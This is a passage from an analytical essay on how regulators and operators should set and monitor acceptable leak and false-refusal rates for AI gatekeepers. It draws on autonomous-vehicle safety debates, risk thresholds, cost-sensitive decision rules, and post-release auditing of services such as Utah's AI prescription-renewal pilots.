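A human-parity standard can vary severalfold depending on which people the AI is compared with. Suppose 100 underwriters each receive the same number of bad applications. Ten careless underwriters let through 60% of them, 80 typical ones let through 10%, and the ten best let through 4%. The average is 14.4%, but it falls to 9.3% without the careless group. An AI that lets through 12% does better than the average for all 100 underwriters but worse than 90 of them.

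The right standard also depends on the AI's role. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) argues that software that looks for skin cancer should outperform dermatologists if it replaces their check-ups, but that a lower standard may be enough if it only adds a check to ordinary visits to a family doctor.

Better equipment can also hide worse judgement. Koopman and Widen describe an analysis in which cars with an automated driving feature crashed an estimated 11% more often with the feature on than off. The cars were still much safer than the average American car, which had older safety equipment. The test described earlier, which gives the AI and human gatekeepers the same information, would reveal the same problem in an AI gatekeeper.

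#### How large a margin?

Koopman argues on his blog, Safe Autonomy, that self-driving cars should be about 10 times safer than human drivers, and perhaps 100 times. Drivers overestimate their own skill and want a car that drives better than they think they do. News outlets give automated crashes more attention, and a design fault could expose a company to claims across its whole fleet. Developers also can't know before release exactly how safe a car will be. The factor of 100 is a design target, based on the assumption that their safety estimates could easily be too high by a factor of 10.

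Only some of these are reasons for a regulator to demand a margin. Bad publicity and lawsuits are mainly the company's problem, whereas uncertainty about safety affects everyone on the road. Public opinion seems to favour a large margin too. Koopman and Widen cite a 2018 survey study in which people would tolerate cars four to five times as safe as human drivers, but would broadly accept them only at about 100 times as safe. These answers are evidence of what people want, but they don't show how much people would give up to get it.

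Delaying a system until it meets a stricter standard can do harm. In 2017, Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, an American research institute, modelled the effect of releasing self-driving cars when they were 10% safer than human drivers instead of waiting until they were nearly perfect. In the long run, waiting saved no lives in any of their scenarios, and in some it led to hundreds of thousands more deaths. Changing Lanes replies that this kind of argument would justify any car that beats the average driver, however it behaved around children.

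The result also depends on whether the technology keeps improving after release. Suppose human gatekeepers let through 1,000 of 10,000 bad requests a year. An AI would let through 800 if released now, or 200 if its developer spent two more years on it. Waiting would let through 400 more bad requests over those two years. If the AI would improve just as quickly in use, waiting has no benefit. But if the developer would stop improving it after release, releasing it now would let through 600 more bad requests every year after the first two, and waiting would make up for the initial 400 within eight months of the later release.

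A release condition can reduce this conflict. In *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Koopman proposes a set of minimum requirements instead of one overall figure. Cars would have to be no more dangerous than comparable human-driven ones, avoid shifting risk onto any identifiable group, and avoid behaviour for which a person would lose their licence. Koopman imagines self-driving cars cutting annual American road deaths from 40,000 to 10,000, with every remaining victim a child on a school crossing. Few people would call that safe enough. An overall leak rate can hide a similar shift in risk, as the lending example showed.

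#### Why driving is an imperfect guide

Seekers can learn how a gatekeeper works, which makes them different from driving hazards such as ice. Changing Lanes expects some people to exploit very cautious cars, but few want to cause a crash, whereas seekers are trying to cause a leak. A tenfold margin over human gatekeepers may add little protection if seekers also make ten times as many attempts.

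Crashes are also easier to count than leaks, and a single leak of dangerous biological material could harm far more people than any car crash. The driving debate helps in choosing a human comparison, but its margins don't transfer directly.

### A fixed limit

In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) propose that a public authority set the highest acceptable failure rate, and the range of conditions in which it applies, before anyone tests the system. Statistical tests would estimate an upper bound on the true failure rate, and the system would pass only if that bound was within the limit. Developers would have to repeat the test after any material update.

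With this order, the authority has to defend its choice in public, and a company can't decide that a result is acceptable after seeing it. Current law often leaves the choice open. The EU's AI Act requires an "appropriate level of accuracy" for high-risk systems but, as Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues point out, doesn't specify what level is appropriate.

Levy and Perl use aviation as their model. Its limit for failures that would prevent an aircraft from flying and landing safely is one in a billion per flight hour. They credit the industry's software standard with an extraordinary record, with no commercial crash attributed to a failure of software certified under it. That record depends on what counts as a failure. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, certified software pushed the nose down after false sensor readings, much as its designers had specified. A gatekeeper can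 similarly meet its failure limit while following a bad rule.

Gatekeeping poses a more serious difficulty because Levy and Perl's method measures failures under random variation, such as glare on a camera or a change of wording, and they state that it doesn't cover deliberate attacks. An AI that fails on one wording in a million easily meets a limit of one in 100,000, but a seeker who discovers one of those wordings succeeds every time. For gatekeepers, the authority would also need to limit how often skilled testers succeed within a given time.

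Very low limits are also hard to verify. Showing with 99% confidence that a failure rate is below one in a billion would take about 4.6 billion direct tests without a failure. Levy and Perl's method needs fewer tests because it fits a bell curve to the AI's confidence scores and uses the curve to estimate how often they would cross the threshold. The scores often don't fit that curve when the text contains random typing errors, though in one check the estimates still came within 0.17 percentage points of the true rate. That would be accurate enough for a limit of 2%, but an error of that size is more than a million times larger than a limit of one in a billion.

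The number chosen as a limit may look more scientific than it is. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, found that most regulators seem to have copied their limits from other industries or countries. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, acceptable annual probabilities ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion. Koessler and colleagues recommend that regulators set limits on severe AI risks, because companies don't bear all the harm, but they think current risk estimates are too unreliable to be the only basis for a release decision.

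#### When people already exceed the limit

Suppose the limit is 2% of bad requests let through, people let through 20% and a new AI lets through 5%. The AI fails, but if the regulator rejects it and changes nothing else, people will go on letting through four times as many bad requests as the AI would have. When a regulator grounds an unsafe aircraft, passengers can take another, but somebody still has to decide the requests that a rejected AI would have handled.

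The regulator has better options. It could hold people to the same limit, by giving them better information or restricting who may decide these requests. It could also approve the AI temporarily, with a deadline for reaching 2%. If one leak could kill thousands, it may have to stop both people and the AI from granting such requests, even though some legitimate users would suffer.

Britain's nuclear regulator uses two limits instead of one. It treats a member of the public's risk of death as unacceptable above one in 10,000 a year and broadly acceptable below one in a million. In between, regulators commonly require an operator to keep reducing the risk until further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth. With limits of 10% and 1%, the AI in this example could start work but would have to keep improving, and the human gatekeepers, who leak 20%, would be the more urgent problem.

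### Comparing with what is already available

Developers of general-purpose AI models often judge a new model by its marginal risk, meaning how much it adds to existing risk. Under Amazon's safety framework, quoted in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), the test is whether a model gives attackers material help "beyond other publicly available research or tools". This approach is easiest to justify for facts that anyone can look up.

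The result depends on what "already available" includes. Ziosi and colleagues report that developers use different baselines: human performance, an earlier state of the world, their own previous model or a competitor's. They cite Alaga and Chen (2025), who warn of a "boiling frog" effect, in which total risk rises unnoticed because the baseline rises with it.

Suppose misuse causes 100 serious incidents a year, and regulators allow each new model to add up to 10% to the current total. If every model adds the full 10%, they all pass, but after eight releases there are 214 incidents a year. If regulators had instead capped the total at 110, 10% above the original 100, the second release would have failed.

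*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) makes the same objection to using existing AI models as the baseline. It also points out that a company can withdraw a model it hosts, but can't recall one whose weights (the numbers that make the model work) people have downloaded. The risk from a rival's hosted model may therefore be temporary, which would make it a poor reason to release weights that create a permanent risk.

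A fixed baseline can justify refusing dangerous information that has since become easy to find, even though refusing it then does little good. A regulator can use both comparisons, judging each refusal policy against what seekers can get today and total risk against a fixed starting point. The human baseline used for parity can also shift. If an operator measures people again after they have come to rely on AI, their errors may include some of the AI's, which would move the baseline closer to the system being judged.

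Koessler and colleagues add that any increase should be stated in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. A leak rate that rises by half might go from 0.01% to 0.015%, which is one extra leak per 20,000 bad requests, or from 20% to 30%, which is 2,000 extra leaks per 20,000. The absolute number of leaks can also mislead if some leaks are much more dangerous than others, so a regulator comparing gatekeepers also needs an estimate of the harm per leak.

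Competition makes this harder. Koessler and colleagues warn that if each company includes the models it expects rivals to release in its baseline, all of them may behave recklessly because each expects the others to.

### Is a stricter standard for AI a double standard?

A leak does the same harm whether a human or an AI made the mistake, so holding AI to a stricter standard needs a reason beyond its being a machine. Schneier on Security's *AI vs. Human Drivers* presents two views on self-driving cars. A neurosurgeon compares them to a treatment that works so well that doctors end the trial early and give it to everyone. The opposing view, from a book on driverless cars, is that a drug company couldn't excuse deaths in a cancer trial by saying that the patients would have died anyway.

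The reply is right that researchers compare deaths among treated patients with deaths in a control group, so a death in a trial doesn't by itself show that the drug is bad. But a trial also has informed volunteers, independent monitoring and rules for stopping. The comparison with drug trials supports similar safeguards for AI more than it supports a lower error rate.

Another complaint is that investigators demand a more detailed record of reasoning from a machine than any human driver could provide. Changing Lanes answers that investigators would want the same record from people if they could get it. But it would be unfair to treat every bad outcome as proof that the machine was at fault. Five other differences between people and AI might justify treating them differently.

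If an AI service attracts more requests, the same leak rate produces more leaks. This is a reason to cap something other than the rate, such as total leaks or harm per 100,000 residents. Koopman similarly argues for counting road deaths per person as well as per mile, because cheap robotaxis could increase traffic. Setting a stricter leak rate is a cruder remedy, since nobody knows in advance how much demand will grow. If demand stays flat, the stricter rate may turn away honest applicants for no benefit.

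Scale also affects which people to compare the AI with. Koopman points out that society accepts 18-year-old drivers partly because they are few and soon improve. A city where everyone drove like an 18-year-old would be much more dangerous. So matching the least competent licensed person should not be enough for an AI that will make most of the decisions.

**Shared errors.** A thousand unrelated leaks over a year and a thousand through one trick in two days give the same annual rate. For routine renewals the total harm may be similar, but the second pattern could overwhelm a hospital or supply an organised group. The Dutch nuclear industry's limits reflect this concern by requiring an accident that would kill ten times as many people to be 100 times less likely. The equivalent for an AI gatekeeper is a limit on how many leaks one weakness can cause before the operator stops it. That requires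 monitoring and a quick way to shut the system down, even if the average rate is lower.

**Liability and deterrence.** Measured leak rates for doctors already include whatever effect the fear of losing their licence for reckless prescribing has. An AI has no such fear, but if it and doctors both have a leak rate of 10%, patients face the same risk from either. Making the company liable addresses this difference better than a stricter standard would, because it compensates victims and gives the company a reason to fix faults.

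Utah's memorandum shows that this incentive can easily disappear. Doctronic's terms of service said it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at the greater of $200 or six months of fees. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy proposed removing the malpractice waiver and lifting the cap for renewal decisions. Seekers may also be less afraid of lying to software than to a doctor who might remember them. If so, more of them will lie, and the operator will need identity checks and shared records.

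Uncertainty is the best reason for a stricter measured rate, at least at first. A non-inferiority test already allows for chance, so adding a tenfold margin for the same uncertainty would count it twice. The test doesn't allow for tricks that testers missed or for later changes, and both justify extra caution. Koessler and colleagues suggest a wider margin where harm is severe or irreversible. The margin should shrink as evidence from real use accumulates.

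**Ease of correction** can favour AI, because one update can remove a fault everywhere. For routine decisions with reversible harm, an operator that can find and fix leaks quickly has a good case for starting at human parity instead of waiting for a large margin over it. The case is much weaker if a leak can't be undone, as with instructions for a weapon, and it largely disappears once people can download the model. Raman and colleagues recommend a margin of safety for dangerous capabilities in downloadable models, for example by setting the limit halfway to the level of a human expert. The developer has to meet the stricter standard before releasing such a model, because it can't tighten the safeguards on copies that other people control.

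## Setting the threshold and checking it in use

Parity, a stricter standard and an absolute limit each cap how often an AI gatekeeper may leak. The operator still has to choose a refusal threshold that keeps the leak rate within that cap, and the best choice depends on how much worse a leak is than a false refusal.

### The cost rule

Let F be the cost of a false refusal, L the cost of a leak, and *p* the probability that a particular request is bad. If the gatekeeper refuses, the request may have been legitimate, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*)F. If the gatekeeper grants it, the expected cost is *p*L. Refusing is cheaper when *p*L > (1 − *p*)F, which rearranges to:

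p > F / (F + L)

The threshold depends only on how bad a leak is relative to a false refusal. If a leak is 20 times as bad, the threshold is 1/21, or about 4.8%. At 100 times it is about 1%, and at 1,000 times about 0.1%. A gatekeeper that follows the rule will therefore refuse many requests that are probably legitimate.

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) applies the same reasoning to card payments. Suppose a bank earns 2% on each honest payment it approves and loses the full amount of each fraudulent one. Refusing an honest customer costs it $20 in goodwill, and catching a fraud is worth $20. The bank should then refuse a $100 payment if the risk of fraud is above about 15%, but a $1,000 payment if it is above about 4%. A gatekeeper whose requests vary in size or danger therefore needs more than one threshold.

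### What the rule assumes

The rule treats each request separately, so the operator has to either account for repeat attempts in L or use a leak rate per seeker. The rule also assumes that the risk estimates are well calibrated, so that, for example, about 5% of the requests with an estimated risk of 5% are bad.

Many safety filters are not well calibrated. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) compares 13 models that screen text for harmful content and reports average calibration errors of about 9 to 26 percentage points. Errors that large near a threshold of 1% or 5% would make the formula useless.

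A badly calibrated system can still rank requests well. In *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) tested AI models on emergency triage, deciding which patients need emergency care. Most of the models gave poorly calibrated probabilities, but the four in the main comparison ranked cases well, with AUCs of 0.95 to 0.99. The researchers suggest that a hospital use a modest sample of cases reviewed by its own clinicians, weight each error by its seriousness, and choose the cut-off with the lowest total. The hospital would have to repeat this from time to time, because the link between scores and real risk can change. It should also check the cut-off on new cases, since the best one in a small sample may be best only by chance.

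Estimates can also go out of date when bad requests become more common. Suppose a system was well calibrated when 2% of requests were bad, and the share then doubles to 4%. If the bad requests look the same as before, Elkan's correction raises an estimate of 3% to about 5.9%. If L is 20 times F, the gatekeeper should now refuse a request it would have been right to grant before.

Applying the threshold with ordinary software is safer than asking a language model to weigh the possible outcomes itself. In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) gave six small models decisions to make and told them how bad each outcome would be. When the models answered without written reasoning, between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted the probabilities they had just stated. They also changed their probabilities when the prompt mentioned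 how bad the outcomes would be, although the evidence was the same. Training reduced both problems. In the triage study, more capable models generally shifted their decisions in the right direction when given this information, but some shifted them much less than they should have.

### A worked example

Suppose a service receives 10,000 requests, of which 200 are bad. Human gatekeepers let through 20% of the bad ones (leaks) and refuse 10% of the legitimate ones (false refusals). The AI system that may replace them can run at three settings: A (20% leaks and 2% false refusals), B (5% and 10%) or C (1% and 30%). The table counts each false refusal as one unit of harm.

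| Gatekeeper | Leaks | False refusals | Cost if L = 20 | Cost if L = 100 | Cost if L = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 40 | 980 | 1,780 | 4,980 | 40,980 |
| AI at A | 40 | 196 | **996** | 4,196 | 40,196 |
| AI at B | 10 | 980 | 1,180 | **1,980** | 10,980 |
| AI at C | 2 | 2,940 | 2,980 | 3,140 | **4,940** |

For example, A's total loss is 40 × 20 + 196 = 996 units when each leak counts as 20. B's is 10 × 100 + 980 = 1,980 when each leak counts as 100, and C's is 2 × 1,000 + 2,940 = 4,940 when each leak counts as 1,000.

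A, which matches the human leak rate, is the best choice only when the harm of a leak is set at 20. If it is set at 1,000, A would do eight times as much harm as C. But an operator who chose C to be safe when the harm of a leak is only 20 would do about three times as much harm as with A, and more than the human gatekeepers did.

The formula gives the same answers. The AI refuses 814 more requests at B than at A, and 30 of them, or 3.7%, are bad. If granting one bad request does as much harm as refusing 20 good ones, the threshold is 4.8%, so the AI should grant these requests. It should refuse them if granting a bad request does as much harm as refusing 100 good ones, because the threshold is then 1%. Moving from B to C means refusing another 1,968 requests, only 0.4% of them bad, so C is worthwhile only if granting a bad request does far more harm than that.

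The operator doesn't need to know exactly how many times as bad a leak is as a false refusal. A does the least harm overall if the ratio is below about 26, B if it is between 26 and 245, and C if it is between 245 and about 3,430. Above that, refusing everyone would do less harm than C. If experts disagree about whether a leak is 50 or 200 times as bad as a false refusal, they should still all choose B.

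The human error rates show whether the change is an improvement, but they play no part in choosing between A, B and C unless a parity standard rules out any setting that wrongly lets through more requests than people do. The relative weight given to the two kinds of error can also affect whether to replace people at all. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) compares judges' bail decisions with those of a risk-scoring algorithm used alone. The judges did better if wrongly treating a defendant as a risk was about as bad as missing a real one, or worse.

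Totals like these are for comparing gatekeepers on the same requests. Elkan warns against using them to compare different groups of applicants, because they count a missed profit as a cost but leave out the profits the lender made.

### Estimating the price of a leak

The expected harm from a leak depends on how often leaks lead to harm and how bad that harm is. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) similarly breaks a risk down into how often someone starts a harmful chain of events, how likely the chain is to run to the end, and how much damage results. Experts estimate each part as a range, and a simulation combines the ranges.

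Suppose 1 in 200 wrongly approved renewals puts a patient in hospital, and the operator judges a hospital stay to be 4,000 times as bad as a typical false refusal. A wrongly approved renewal is then, on average, as bad as 4,000 / 200, or 20, false refusals. The operator can estimate the harm from a false refusal by following up refused applicants, as described earlier.

Any threshold treats a leak as worth some number of false refusals, even if the operator refuses to state that number. Stating it lets other people challenge it. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues point out that multiplying one kind of error by a fixed factor assumes that a death can be weighed against the efficiency of a health service, which many ethicists dispute. For leaks that could kill thousands, an operator can set an absolute limit first, then use the weighting to choose among the settings that meet it.

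### The price implied by human decisions

What people refuse shows how bad they consider a leak, even if they have never discussed it. *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests* gives the example of a man who would have a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer were 20% or more. He is treating a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy, because a 20% risk means odds of one to four.

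Working out how many false refusals gatekeepers would accept to prevent one leak requires knowing how both errors would change if they moved their threshold, which a single pair of error rates doesn't show. Suppose that if the people in the example were slightly stricter, they would stop 4 more leaks but wrongly refuse another 120 applicants. If they were slightly more lenient, they would let through 4 more leaks but wrongly refuse 60 fewer applicants. By keeping their current threshold, they behave as if one leak is as bad as somewhere between 15 and 30 false refusals. An evaluator could estimate these trade-offs by comparing strict and lenient colleagues who receive similar requests.

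The weight that gatekeepers implicitly give a leak may have little to do with the harm it does. A doctor who could lose a licence over an overdose but hears nothing about untreated pain will act as if leaks do great harm. An underwriter who earns a fee for each contract will act as if they do little. Other gatekeepers apply a cut-off that somebody chose years ago for reasons nobody remembers. An operator who sets the AI's threshold to match these people also adopts their incentives and habits.

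Poor judgement can also look like a preference. An underwriter who checks only credit scores may let through a lot of fraud without thinking that fraud is harmless. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) gives a formal method for inferring from people's decisions how bad they consider each kind of error. It treats people who choose from a limited set of rules separately from those who choose the best possible rule.

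Averaging error rates across gatekeepers can also mislead. Feng, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical Tests for Replacing Human Decision Makers with Algorithms*, show that the average of several doctors' error rates can make the group look less discerning than its members are. Suppose half of a group had the error rates of setting A and half those of setting C. Together they would leak 10.5% and wrongly refuse 16%, both worse than setting B, even though a single system can produce all three settings without becoming more or less discerning. If we used that average to calculate how the group weighs leaks against wrongful refusals, the result would describe nobody in it. Feng and colleagues add that doctors may accept more false alarms for patients they consider frailer, so even one doctor may not weigh the two errors the same way for every patient.

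An AI system's decisions also imply a trade-off between kinds of error. When the triage researchers did not specify how bad each error was, the trade-off implied by the models' decisions varied widely between models and with how much reasoning they did. Asking a model to describe its trade-off is a poor way to learn it. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) found in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* that all the models they tested on medical diagnosis struggled to describe the trade-offs that best explained their own decisions.

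### When to escalate

Escalation has its own cost and its own errors. If E is the cost of the delay and the review, and reviewers leak a share *h* of bad requests and wrongly refuse a share *r* of legitimate ones, the expected cost of escalating is:

E + phL + (1 − p)rF

The gatekeeper should escalate when the expected loss from escalating is lower than that from either granting or refusing. Suppose F is 1, L is 100 and E is 0.2. If reviewers never made mistakes, the AI should escalate every request with a risk between 0.2% and 80%. If they grant 20% of harmful requests and refuse 10% of legitimate ones, like the people in the example, the range shrinks to between about 0.4% and 3.3%. Above 3.3%, the AI should refuse, because escalating would give the seeker another chance to get a risky request approved by a lenient reviewer.

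In the worked example, the AI could escalate the 2,782 requests that it would refuse at C but grant at A. The same reviewers would let through about 8 of the 38 bad requests among them and wrongly refuse about 274 legitimate applicants. Including the AI's own errors and the reviews themselves, the total is about 1,987 units, almost the same as the 1,980 for B without escalation. If the reviewers let through only 5% of the bad requests, the total would fall to about 1,417. Escalation therefore needs good reviewers, and enough of them to avoid a long queue, which raises both the delay and the error rate.

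Some requests should go to a person whatever their score. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) describes pilots by four companies in Utah. One of them, Legion Health, renews some psychiatric medicines. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, its AI must immediately escalate patients who show signs of suicidal thoughts, mania, pregnancy or severe side effects, and anyone who asks for a human.

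### Checks after release

At setting B, the AI grants 8,830 of the 10,000 requests, and only 10 of those grants are leaks. A random second review of 300 grants would usually find no leaks. The AI refuses the other 1,170 requests, 980 of them wrongly, so a review of 300 refusals would find about 250 mistakes. Random review is therefore a good way to measure false refusals but a slow way to find leaks. The operator can review more of the grants that scored just below the threshold, then weight the results to correct for the uneven sampling. Some of the sample should still come from the lowest scores, because requests that successfully trick the AI would score there.

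Planting bad requests in the normal queue, with the same precautions as in the tests before release, reveals leaks much faster. The planted requests should include recent tricks and change often.

Suppose the operator plants 100 tests a week and B still leaks 5% of them. An alarm set at 12 or more leaks a week would go off by chance only about once every four or five years. If the leak rate rose to 20%, the alarm would almost certainly go off within a week. If it rose to 10%, the alarm would take about three weeks on average. The operator should also watch the results for each type of request, because a trick that works every time on one type may barely change the total.

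Other warning signs can appear within hours. These include a sudden change in the number of requests, the share that the AI refuses or escalates, or the spread of risk scores, and a burst of similarly worded requests from many accounts. None of these proves that the AI is answering requests it should refuse, but each is a reason to review the affected requests immediately.

Appeals are more useful for finding faults than for estimating an error rate. For instance, if several people from one clinic win appeals in the same week, the AI may be misreading that clinic's records. Someone who did not make the original decision should hear the appeal, and the operator should look for other applicants with the same problem.

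The operator should decide in advance what results will lead it to tighten or suspend the system. Utah's AI sandbox, for example, has termination triggers in case problems emerge, according to HIT Consultant (2026). The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy also required Doctronic to show consistent safety before moving to lighter review, using an established method to score the risk in each disagreement between the AI and a physician.

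Under Legion's agreement, review drops to a random monthly sample only after physicians have agreed with the AI in more than 98% of the first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000. But the rate of agreement is the wrong measure, for the reasons given earlier. If 8 of the 1,000 requests should have been refused, an AI that renewed everything would agree with a perfect reviewer 99.2% of the time and pass the second stage.

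A better rule for the example would use the planted tests. If 12 or more of the week's 100 tests leak, the operator switches from B to C that day and looks for the cause. C would wrongly refuse about 1,960 more people per 10,000 requests, so the rule should also limit how long the switch can last. The operator should be more careful about suspending the AI, because the requests then go back to people who leak 20%. Suspension makes sense if the AI has become worse than they are, or if seekers are exploiting a weakness that even C does not stop. Where one leak could be catastrophic, a single confirmed leak should be enough to suspend the system. Loosening the threshold again should require at least as much evidence as the first approval did.

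### Why the human baseline ages

Like the content moderators described earlier, people who are left with only the hard requests will seem to get worse. Suppose half of the 200 bad requests are easy to spot and half are hard, and people leak 5% of the easy ones and 35% of the hard ones, an average of 20%. If they see only the hard ones, their measured leak rate rises to 35% even though their skill hasn't changed. An AI that leaks 30% of all bad requests would now appear to beat them, although they leaked only 20% of that same mix.

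Human gatekeepers who rarely see routine requests may lose their sense of what is normal, though a smaller caseload could give them time to be more careful.

The original test requests, with the answers people gave before the changeover, remain a fixed comparison for each new version of the AI. But that set will become outdated too, as seekers invent new stories. The operator should also send a small random share of all new requests, perhaps 2%, to people who decide without seeing the AI's answer. The two samples help distinguish changes in how people decide from changes in the requests.

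### What to record

As Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues explain, the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to list their accuracy measures, justify them, and state the expected accuracy overall and for relevant groups. An outsider needs more than that to judge a refusal threshold. The operator may have to keep the exact test requests and detection methods confidential, but a regulator should be able to find all of the following on one page:

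- The requests the AI decides, the rules that make a request bad, and the information the AI can see.
- The exact version of the AI, its safeguards and its refusal threshold.
- Who chose the threshold, and whether they gain from grants or pay for leaks.
- The human leak rate and false refusal rate, with the date, method, number of cases and confidence intervals.
- The AI's two error rates on the same requests, at the chosen threshold and at least two others.
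- Separate results for each important type of bad request and group of legitimate applicants.
- The chance that a persistent seeker eventually succeeds, and any limit on attempts.
- The price of a leak in false refusals, the range of estimates, and the prices at which a different threshold would be better.
- The standard the AI has to meet, any absolute limit, and the reasons for both.
- The expected number of leaks and false refusals in a year.
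- Which requests the AI escalates, how long people wait, and how often the reviewers make mistakes.
- How a refused applicant can correct the record, appeal or reach a person.
- The number of planted tests and second reviews each month, and who outside the company sees the results.
- The results that will lead the operator to tighten or suspend the system, who must act, how quickly, and who will handle the requests in the meantime.
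- The date of the next full test of the AI and the human baseline, and the events that would bring it forward.
- Known weaknesses, and anything the operator has not tested.
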